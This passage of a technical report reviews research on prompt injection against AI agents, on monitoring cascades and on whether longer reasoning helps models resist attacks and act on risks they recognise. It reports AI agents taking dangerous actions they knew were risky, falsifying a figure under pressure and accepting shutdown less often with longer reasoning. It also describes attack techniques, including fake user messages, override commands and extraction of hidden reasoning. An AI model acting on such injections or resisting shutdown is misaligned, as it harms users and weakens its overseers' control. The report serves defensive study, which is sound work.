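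The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade's advantage over Flash alone may be due to chance. The error measure also suits a chat service, where attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful, so it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Monitoring an agent that can delete a live database would need a very different weighting, and a different cascade might then perform best.

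In *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), the savings look almost as good, but the decisions are much worse. *StepShield* is closer to the subject of this report because it studies coding agents that go beyond their task, for instance by copying secrets or creating a hidden way back into a system. The cheap check compares each step with 847 text patterns associated with security problems. It settled 74.2% of steps alone and sent the other 25.8% to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Since matching text costs practically nothing, this cut the cost of monitoring by 74%, from 30 cents to about 8 cents per 1,000 steps. The saving barely changed when the share of runs that went wrong was varied from 1% to 20%.

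On 216 runs that they had kept apart from development, the cascade performed far worse than the language model alone:

| | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The cascade caught fewer bad runs than either of its parts did alone. The patterns often gave wrong results with high confidence, and those steps were never sent to the language model. The patterns also tended to be triggered by the wrong thing, on average five steps before the violation. Runs in this dataset average about 13 steps, so 1,000 steps make up roughly 80 runs. If all of those runs were harmless, using the cascade instead of the language model alone would save 22 cents but stop about 30 more of them.

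But the comparison changes with the test data. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the cascade stopped 25.8% of harmless runs and the language model stopped 36.4%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had used the larger set's templates to develop the patterns. All the runs were synthetic, and the harmless runs in both sets were deliberate counterparts to the bad ones, so neither set gives a reliable false-alarm rate for ordinary work.

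A cascade's reliability is therefore limited by how accurate the first check is on the cases it settles alone. A company can test this by sending a random sample of those cases to the stronger reviewer and counting the disagreements. Dangerous actions are rare, so finding many misses would take a large sample, but confident false alarms like the ones in StepShield would show up quickly.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

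Some AI services do the opposite and send risky requests to a less capable model. This makes sense if the main danger is that a capable model would give too much help to someone with bad intentions. Someone trying to break into computers gets less useful help, but innocent questions still get an answer.

Sending a case to a weaker model would be a bad way to prevent an agent's own mistakes, because such a model is more likely to misjudge whether a database is live or what the user meant. A developer worried about both mistakes and misuse needs to work out which one a case involves before choosing where to send it. That may be difficult when the same request, such as testing a company's network for weaknesses, could come from an attacker or the company's own security team.

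## Whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack

Researchers can test whether longer reasoning improves a model's decisions by attacking the model at different reasoning budgets and counting how often the attacks succeed. If longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool, a developer can defend a single risky action by raising its reasoning budget, without retraining the model or knowing what the attack will look like. This defence would apply both to the agent, which may be reading an attacker's text, and to its reviewer.

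### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Much of the optimism goes back to January 2025, when OpenAI published experiments on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) asked the models for different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models used. They didn't train the models against the attacks and, except in the image tests, didn't prompt them to use the extra reasoning for security.

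In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These goals are harmless, but it is clear whether the attacker reached them. In a test closer to an agent's work, the model received a question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a certain word. Zaremba and colleagues also tested misleading images, requests for harmful information, and compliance with clear rules from OpenAI's own policies.

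Some attacks filled the marked passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and longer passages made them stronger. In other attacks, a second model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. On the mathematics problems, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. On the web pages, the success rate reached zero in most settings.

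The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct answer, a model that barely reasoned was fairly safe, probably because it couldn't work out how to compute that. With a little more reasoning it could, and attacks succeeded more often. The success rate fell only when the model reasoned even longer. A developer who slightly raises a very small reasoning budget could therefore make an agent easier to attack.

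Forty human testers also tried to get forbidden content out of o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. Zaremba and colleagues then tried the successful prompts at the other levels, and 36% of them worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning roughly doubled the work of breaking the model, which is useful but far from enough to stop the attacks.

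A model can reason for a long time in a particular case and still be vulnerable. At every level of requested effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult cases might also cause both the long reasoning and the failures. One prompt that an attacker could use made o1-mini reason much less and fall for attacks more often, while o1-preview mostly resisted it. Software that sets a high reasoning budget before a risky action should therefore check how much of it the model used.

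### Why the model needs a clear rule

Extra reasoning did little to protect the model against requests for harmful information. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort, often by rewording the request to remove any sign of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as a violation. When asked how people had plagiarised academic work in the past, for example, the model described common methods in general terms. The automated grader marked this as a failure, but Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it. Human graders often disagree about such cases too.

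Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must separate instructions from data, a rule about what is allowed must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to the case. Their experiments show only that more reasoning helps with applying the rule. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't make a vague law precise by thinking about it.

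For agents, this suggests that longer reasoning will help more with some rules than with others. "Never send secret keys to an outside address" is clear, and a model that thinks for longer has a better chance of noticing that a complicated command would break it. "Ignore instructions in files" is also clear but often wrong, because users sometimes ask agents to follow the setup instructions in a file. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in Claude Code's reviewer involved the vaguer question of whether something the user had said amounted to permission. More reasoning may not help much there until the developer defines what counts as permission.

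### Open models, and reasoning that an attacker can read

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, their software cut off the reasoning and asked for the final answer. If a model stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

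Resistance to prompt injection generally rose with the reasoning budget. The share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75% at the largest budget. Its success rate at protecting a secret key from users who tried to extract it also rose, from around 60% to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. In the injection tests, Wu and colleagues had explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions in the data, and they credit the gains mainly to this. Their results therefore fit the idea that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has.

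These figures count only the final answer. Some providers also show users the reasoning, and Wu and colleagues argue that exposed reasoning grows riskier with length. Suppose that each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The probability that a chain of *L* tokens reveals it at least once is then at least

*1 − (1 − p)ᴸ*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

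Whatever *p* is, showing more of the same reasoning can never reduce the chance that a secret appears somewhere in it. But the argument that a leak becomes nearly certain requires the risk to stay above a fixed minimum at every token, and it may well not. A model that has decided to withhold a key could reason about other things for the next 10,000 tokens with almost no risk of revealing it. If the risk per token starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every 1,000 tokens, the total chance of a leak never exceeds about 13%, however long the model reasons.

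The decline that Wu and colleagues measured was still steep. One 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. However, they counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the forbidden material, even if the final answer was safe. They consider the result less worrying for prompt injection, where the attacker mainly wants to change the final output, than for secrets and dangerous instructions, which an attacker can simply read in the reasoning. Someone who plants text on a web page will usually never see the agent's reasoning.

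Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers can sometimes extract it. In a public competition, testers extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

The argument is stronger when a model can call tools while it reasons, because a mistake then has consequences even if the model corrects itself later. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make calls in the middle of their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that one of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models withstood fell from 100% to about 87%. The calls weren't real and the models had no built-in ability to make them, so this is weak evidence about current agents. A developer can limit the danger by holding every call for review, including those made mid-reasoning.

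### Does reasoning help most where a model is already robust?

OpenAI's tests on images were less encouraging than its tests on text. Attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025). *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, their paper, proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. It holds that extra computation helps more against an attack when the parts of the attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. The idea is that a model has to make sense of an input before it can apply a rule to it. If a distorted picture of a ball already looks like a cube to the model, further reasoning may still treat it as a cube.

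McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related vision models that differed in how much adversarial training they had received, meaning practice on deliberately distorted images. Under attack, the three averaged scores of 1, 20 and 62 on four standard benchmarks. In the main experiment, the model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object. An attacker with full access to the model adjusted the image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. As a defence, the prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image. McDonald and colleagues repeated this description up to five times as a simple way of spending more computation. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed over 12 variations:

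| Adversarial training | Large distortions, no description | Large distortions, description five times | Small distortions, no description | Small distortions, description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 | Attack failed | Attack failed |

As the hypothesis predicts, the most robust model gained the most, and the lightly trained model gained much more once the distortions were small enough to resemble those in its training. But giving the description just once raised the heavily trained model's figure from 25.4 steps to 50.8, so having the rule at all mattered more than applying extra computation to it.

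McDonald and colleagues also had the models reason in writing, rather than just repeat a sentence, about 200 images that earlier researchers had altered to fool other systems. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62% to 73% with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. The largest gain exceeds the smallest by just 4.5 percentage points, or nine images, which is weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

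A more persuasive test used a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning per image added little robustness to the original model but significantly helped a version whose image-processing component had been adversarially trained.

All of these tests used images, and most used small models. Agents mainly read text, and a planted instruction in plain English is probably a far less unusual input for a language model than a distorted image. If the hypothesis does carry over to text, a developer can't make a vulnerable agent robust by raising its reasoning budget, and should first choose or train a more robust one.

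### When an agent decides to follow an injection

In October 2026, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, published a study of agents that carry out tasks with tools. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, workplace chat, office and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. They replayed each task up to the point where the agent first read the injection, then let the agent finish it several times with thinking switched off and several times with it on. The attack success rates were:

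| Agent | Tasks | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four kinds | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and chat | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and chat | 13% | 12% |

Thinking made the two Qwen3 models safer but made Nemotron and Gemini easier to attack. The most striking result is Nemotron's rise from 6% to 51%. Perhaps Nemotron couldn't carry out the attacker's task without thinking, much as o1 needed some reasoning before it could multiply its answer by seven. Jia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it fits Gemini less well because Gemini followed most of the injections even without thinking.

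Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when an agent decides to follow an injection. Let *p(s)* be the share of reruns from starting point *s* in which the agent follows it, and let *m* be the average of that share over all starting points. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the injection is then

*V = variance of p(s) / (m × (1 − m))*

*V* is 1 if an agent always follows the injection in half of the tasks and never in the other half, and 0 if it follows the injection half of the time in every task. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it, so part of the decision was made during the reasoning. On the banking tasks, Jia and colleagues also restarted the agent partway through its reasoning to see how much of the outcome was still undecided. They estimate that 66% of the variation was fixed when the agent read the injection,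 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70% of it.

The benefit of thinking also depended on the kind of attack. On the banking tasks, thinking reduced the success rate of an injection disguised as a message from the user from 60% to 38%. It reduced the success rate of an open command to ignore previous instructions only from 36% to 29%, although the agent reasoned for about as long. This slightly complicates the view that reasoning needs a clear rule, because the agent gained more when two requests both seemed to come from its user. This is probably because an agent needs some reasoning to detect a fake user message but can recognize an open override almost immediately.

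If an agent decides during its reasoning whether to follow an injection, a check that scans only the incoming text may spot the injection but can't fully predict the decision. A check on the finished tool call avoids this problem. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the calls the agent had issued, they almost perfectly distinguished the runs that followed the injection from those that didn't. Jia and colleagues object that a check this late leaves no time to intervene, but software can hold each call until a reviewer approves it.

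Thinking also makes tests less reliable. For the Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama models, two runs of the same task without thinking gave the same result 90% to 99% of the time. With thinking, agreement ranged from 65% to 94%. Running each attack only once can therefore give the wrong size for a small effect, or even the wrong direction. The study also has a weakness. Nearly all the starting points came from runs of Qwen3-8B without thinking, so most of the other agents continued from a history that another model had written.

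### Claude with and without thinking

Results are also mixed for stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives attack success rates for several Claude models with thinking on and off in three settings. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 computer-use scenarios, where the model operates a screen as a person would. The browsing tests used attacks by professional testers in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts each.

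The last two columns add safeguards: only the probes that scan tool outputs for coding and computer use, and the whole of auto mode for browsing. The figures are shares of all attempts that succeeded, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5 only with thinking:

| | Thinking | No thinking | Thinking, with safeguards | No thinking, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 2.09% | 4.11% |
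| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | – | 0.41% | – |
| **Computer use** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 5.11% | 3.75% |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% | 1.46% | 3.82% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | – | 0.46% | – |
| **Browsing** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% | 0% | 0% |
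| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | – | 0% | – |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often with thinking on in four of the nine possible comparisons and more often in five. Most of the differences are too small to matter, but the two largest, both for Opus 4.8, go in opposite directions. Thinking cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. The number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded also fell in coding, from 38 to 23 of 40, and rose in browsing, from 60 to 81 of 129. Anthropic doesn't explain why the effects differ. A developer who had tested Opus 4.8 only on coding might well have turned on thinking for browsing too, making the model considerably easier to attack there.

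For Opus 5, all the gaps are small. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded with thinking and 11 without, all in a single scenario, which is too little evidence to show a trend. These low rates also leave little room for thinking to help, so the figures for Opus 5 can't show whether robust models benefit more from reasoning, as the RICH hypothesis predicts. Anthropic only switched thinking on or off, so the table doesn't show the effect of giving a larger thinking budget to a model that already thinks.

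The safeguards had a more consistent effect. For Opus 4.8 in coding, thinking alone cut successful attacks by 60%, the probes alone by 76%, and both together by 88%. In browsing, auto mode reduced the rate to one success in 1,290 attempts with or without thinking, so thinking no longer made the model easier to attack. The probes were much less effective for Opus 4.8 in computer use. They reduced the share of successful attempts by 28% with thinking and 40% without, but the number of scenarios with at least one success didn't fall.

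The zeros aren't good evidence that auto mode is so much better than probes alone, because the browsing attacks were different and had only ten attempts per scenario instead of 200. In coding, with thinking and probes, only 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but repeated attempts let the attacker break four of the 40 scenarios at least once. The tests also don't measure how often the safeguards would interrupt harmless work.

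Using a newer model made a bigger difference than turning on thinking. With thinking on and no safeguards, attacks in coding succeeded about 13 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. This comparison may overstate Opus 5's advantage, because the coding attacker had practised on an earlier set of models. A model's robustness can also differ between settings. Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in coding but nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in browsing.

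The security company Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute and other partners to build a separate benchmark that compares models across developers. With all models using thinking, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on one attempt was 3.1%, which would compound to 38% over 15 attempts if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The measured rate is about half of that, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. This gap is also a reason to distrust the constant-risk formula for exposed reasoning, which compounds in the same way.

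Anthropic's later models have kept improving on this benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on it at the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, so Mythos 5 is now two versions out of date.

### Claude Code and Codex under the same attacks

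In practice, the agent's reasoning, its model and its reviewer all work together, and a test of finished products measures the combination. Anthropic commissioned one from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, and tested the versions of both products that were current in mid-July 2026:

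| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% |
| Claude Code with permission checks off (average of recent models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with its automated reviewer (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access and no reviewer (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at "high", at least one step below their maximum. Sol was still much easier to attack, so maximum reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. But the test can't show whether more reasoning makes a model easier or harder to attack, because each model ran at only one level and the companies, models and products also differed.

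The clearest comparison is within Codex, where the automated reviewer cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720, a 69% reduction, with the same model and reasoning effort. In Claude Code, the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode added.

Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it while promoting auto mode, which is a reason for some caution. The attackers had tuned their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. If anything, that should have favoured Codex, unless Anthropic had since trained its newer models against similar attacks. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the test left out protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published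 the results. Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent tests, so even with no successes in 72 scenarios, an attack might still be able to succeed in as many as 4% of such scenarios.

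## Whether longer reasoning improves judgment

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, by judging an action badly. Good judgment requires noticing that an action is risky, weighing the risk correctly, and acting on the result. For example, before altering a database, an agent should notice that the database might be live, work out that a small chance of a $10,000 loss outweighs a $50 delay, and then hold back the command. These abilities are different from skill at solving hard problems, so a model that can prove theorems may still delete the wrong table.

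Longer reasoning could improve one of these abilities without improving the others. Mythos 5, for example, noticed that its target might be real but went ahead anyway.

### Noticing a risk

The evidence that longer reasoning helps is strongest for noticing harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when a model combines information from different parts of a text. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the share of safe responses across different text lengths rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning. In most of the unsafe responses at low effort, the model had combined the information but hadn't recognised the result as harmful.

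An agent on a long task is in a similar position, because the clue that a database is live may be hundreds of tool calls earlier. But reasoning can't reveal a fact that the agent never looked up. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares six models at default and high effort. On 28 tasks that call for initiative, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it may have reasoned about things it should have looked up. Across all six models, resistance to unsafe pressure barely changed, but it was already close to the maximum score.

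A guard model that only sorts text into safe and unsafe may not need written reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that the same base model was about equally accurate whether it was trained with or without reasoning. This could mean that reasoning adds nothing to moderation, or that the benchmarks are too easy to show what it adds. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that decides when to reason, trained with a reward that discourages reasoning on easy cases. Without that reward, the guard soon reasoned about nearly everything. But because the reward depends on difficulty, it can also discourage reasoning on easy cases with high stakes.

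### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Judging a risk requires giving each piece of evidence the right weight, and longer reasoning can interfere with this. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used tasks designed to find out when it does. The paper tested nine models that are now old: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

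They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the Claude and open-weight models for anything from no reasoning to about 16,000 tokens, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. In the natural version, they had each model answer every question five times without a set reasoning length, then compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

| Task | What the model has to do | Notable results as reasoning got longer |
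|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Count two objects and ignore irrelevant mathematics | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions (natural version) |
| Misleading Python | Count two objects and ignore irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%, while o3 improved (controlled version) |
| Grades, no examples | Predict a student's grade from habits such as study and sleep | Opus 4's errors grew; results for other models were mixed |
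| Grades, with examples | Make the same prediction after seeing 8 or 16 solved cases | Little change for most models |
| Zebra Puzzles | Solve a logic puzzle with many linked clues | Mixed in the controlled version; accuracy fell in the natural version |

The Claude models failed by repeatedly returning to irrelevant details, while OpenAI's models mostly ignored those but were misled by familiar wording. One question resembled the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but asked only how many rooms it had mentioned, which was one. On questions like this, o3 did better when extra distractions hid the resemblance. In the grades task, Opus 4 began by relying on hours of study, the best predictor, and shifted towards sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Solved examples largely prevented this shift.

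The grades task is probably the closest to reviewing an agent's actions, because a reviewer also has to decide which of many clues matter. It suggests that a few past cases with known outcomes might help a reviewer more than a larger reasoning budget.

These results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not that it usually does. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The natural version also can't show that longer reasoning causes errors, since a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly. The controlled version is better evidence of cause, and its results were more mixed.

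Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety-related tasks, in which models choose between answers about topics such as being shut down. Most of the trends were flat or noisy. They emphasise one exception, a self-preservation task in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with short reasoning but 47% with longer reasoning. o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. These are answers to a questionnaire, so they are weak evidence of what either model would do as an agent.

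Studies of newer models use different tasks but also find uneven effects. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how well models operate a computer, raising reasoning effort from low to high helped five of ten models and made no difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from a 13.5% success rate to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps. *Brief Is Better* (2026) reports that long reasoning can lead agents to call functions that don't exist.

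Longer reasoning can raise a model's average score even as the model starts failing some questions it used to solve. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It gained 21 questions but lost five others, failing all four attempts at each. These questions test skill, but the same could happen with decisions about dangerous actions. A developer who raises an agent's reasoning budget should check whether it now fails any high-stakes cases it used to get right.

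### Probabilities and dilemmas

If a routing rule relies on an agent's risk estimates, those estimates need to be well calibrated, meaning that events the agent gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Researchers often test calibration by asking for a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. More effort widened the ranges but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value.

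*QuantSightBench* (2026) reports the opposite for forecasting, where more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, though GPT-5.1 gained very little. The effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of question. Neither study tests judgments of how likely an action is to do damage.

A little thinking can greatly improve a model's choice when the best answer can be calculated. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a problem in which a model must decide when to stop and accept what it has. The model made the best final choice in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking, compared with 74 without. But answers took longer at higher effort, and the share that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. This delay matters if an agent is waiting to apply an urgent fix.

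Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so researchers can measure whether thinking changes a model's verdict but not whether it improves it. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios with thinking off or minimal, and again with more thinking. Each model changed between 1% and 9% of its verdicts. On the 21 scenarios where the models had initially disagreed, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of that rise was probably due to chance, because Madur selected these scenarios for their initial disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence about the effects of long reasoning.

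Thinking can still change a particular model's choices a lot. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of dilemmas about allocating healthcare, DeepSeek-v4-Pro chose one of the two patients 32.8% of the time without thinking and 1.7% with it. Most of the other models hardly changed.

### Knowing a risk and acting on it

A model may know that an action is dangerous and take it anyway. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this with 328 recorded runs in which an agent using simulated tools had done something risky. They turned each run into three tests:

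1. **Knowing:** the model reads a general description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they matter, and says whether it is risky.
2. **Spotting:** the model reads the actual run and says whether it is risky.
3. **Avoiding:** the model takes over the run just before the risky action and decides what to do next.

They then repeated the third test with safety guidelines in the agent's prompt, and with a separate verifier that criticised each proposed action before it ran. These are the pass rates for six of the models:

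| Model | Knowing | Spotting | Avoiding | Avoiding, with guidelines | Avoiding, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 or V3 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% | 42.1% | 64.6% |
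| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

(Tang and colleagues label the ordinary DeepSeek model V2.5 in some results and V3 in others.)

R1, the only specialised reasoning model, spotted far more risks than the ordinary DeepSeek model but avoided only slightly more of them. In general, the gap between spotting and avoiding risks was no smaller for more capable models. But with the safety guidelines, R1 avoided 69.2% of the risks, more than any other model given them. This fits the evidence from attacks, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model apply a rule it has been given.

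The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The third test was much stricter, because a model passed only if an automated grader gave its actions the highest safety score. In every run, an agent had also already gone wrong, so the low pass rates don't apply to ordinary work.

Newer models still have the problem. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) paused agents' runs at dangerous moments, sometimes changed one fact, and asked 20 models to continue. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the agent learns that the computer is running either video-editing software or a monitor in an intensive care unit. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was no safe way,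 frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases and open-weight models in 58% to 83%. Models that recognised the risk acted more safely on the whole, but not always.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied why three open-weight models would judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. They altered the activations behind the verdict and measured how much the model's preference for the action changed. At their standard strength, the effect was only 1% to 4% as large as that of altering the activations that control the action directly. Making an agent more confident in its verdict may therefore do little to stop it. Software that refuses to run a call after a "block" verdict doesn't depend on the connection between the agent's verdict and its preference.

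What a model reasons about seems to matter as well as how long it reasons. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked small open models what a person in a difficult situation should do, then put them in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital loses a bonus that pays for three jobs unless an employee reports a false waiting time. OLMo-3-7B judged that the employee should report the true figure, but it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. Two of the five models had a gap between judgment and action across the whole set of scenarios. In both, the gap was smaller when the model first reasoned about the stakes than when it first did an equally long task unrelated to morals.

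This reasoning moved the models towards whatever rule the scenario stated, even when following it would harm somebody. With OLMo-3, the effect was about as strong in those cases as in the others. An agent that reasons longer about a badly written policy may therefore follow it more faithfully.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes agents that received reports of bugs that didn't exist, so the right action was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest of four levels, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more than raising the reasoning effort.

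### A second opinion

A developer can add a verifier to criticize an agent's work instead of letting the agent think for longer. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, eight models avoided an average of 14% of the risks without help, 45% with safety guidelines and 69% with the verifier. The verifier was the same model as the agent in a different role, so the improvement didn't require a more capable reviewer. Most of the improvement came from a single round of criticism, and the agents remained about as helpful as with the guidelines. The verifier's gain over guidelines was 45 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but only 9 for R1, a reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning and a second opinion partly provide the same benefit.

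A second reviewer that uses a different model may help more than longer reasoning if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of dangerous actions. A second reviewer with the same miss rate and unrelated mistakes would reduce the combined rate to 4%. If the second reviewer instead missed 70% of the actions the first had missed, the combined rate would be 14%, and longer reasoning would help more if it cut the first reviewer's miss rate below 14%. The second reviewer also adds false alarms if either one can stop an action.

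Withholding the agent's explanations from the second reviewer also helps, as it did for the monitor that reviewed Mythos 5's run. The agent can't gain this kind of independence by thinking longer, because it starts from its own mistaken beliefs.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guards that predict the consequences of an agent's action and pass the prediction to the agent. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers altered the predictions, so the agents may have been responding to the presence of a warning rather than its content. That might be enough for an obviously dangerous command, but an agent that becomes cautious after any warning will also abandon harmless actions.

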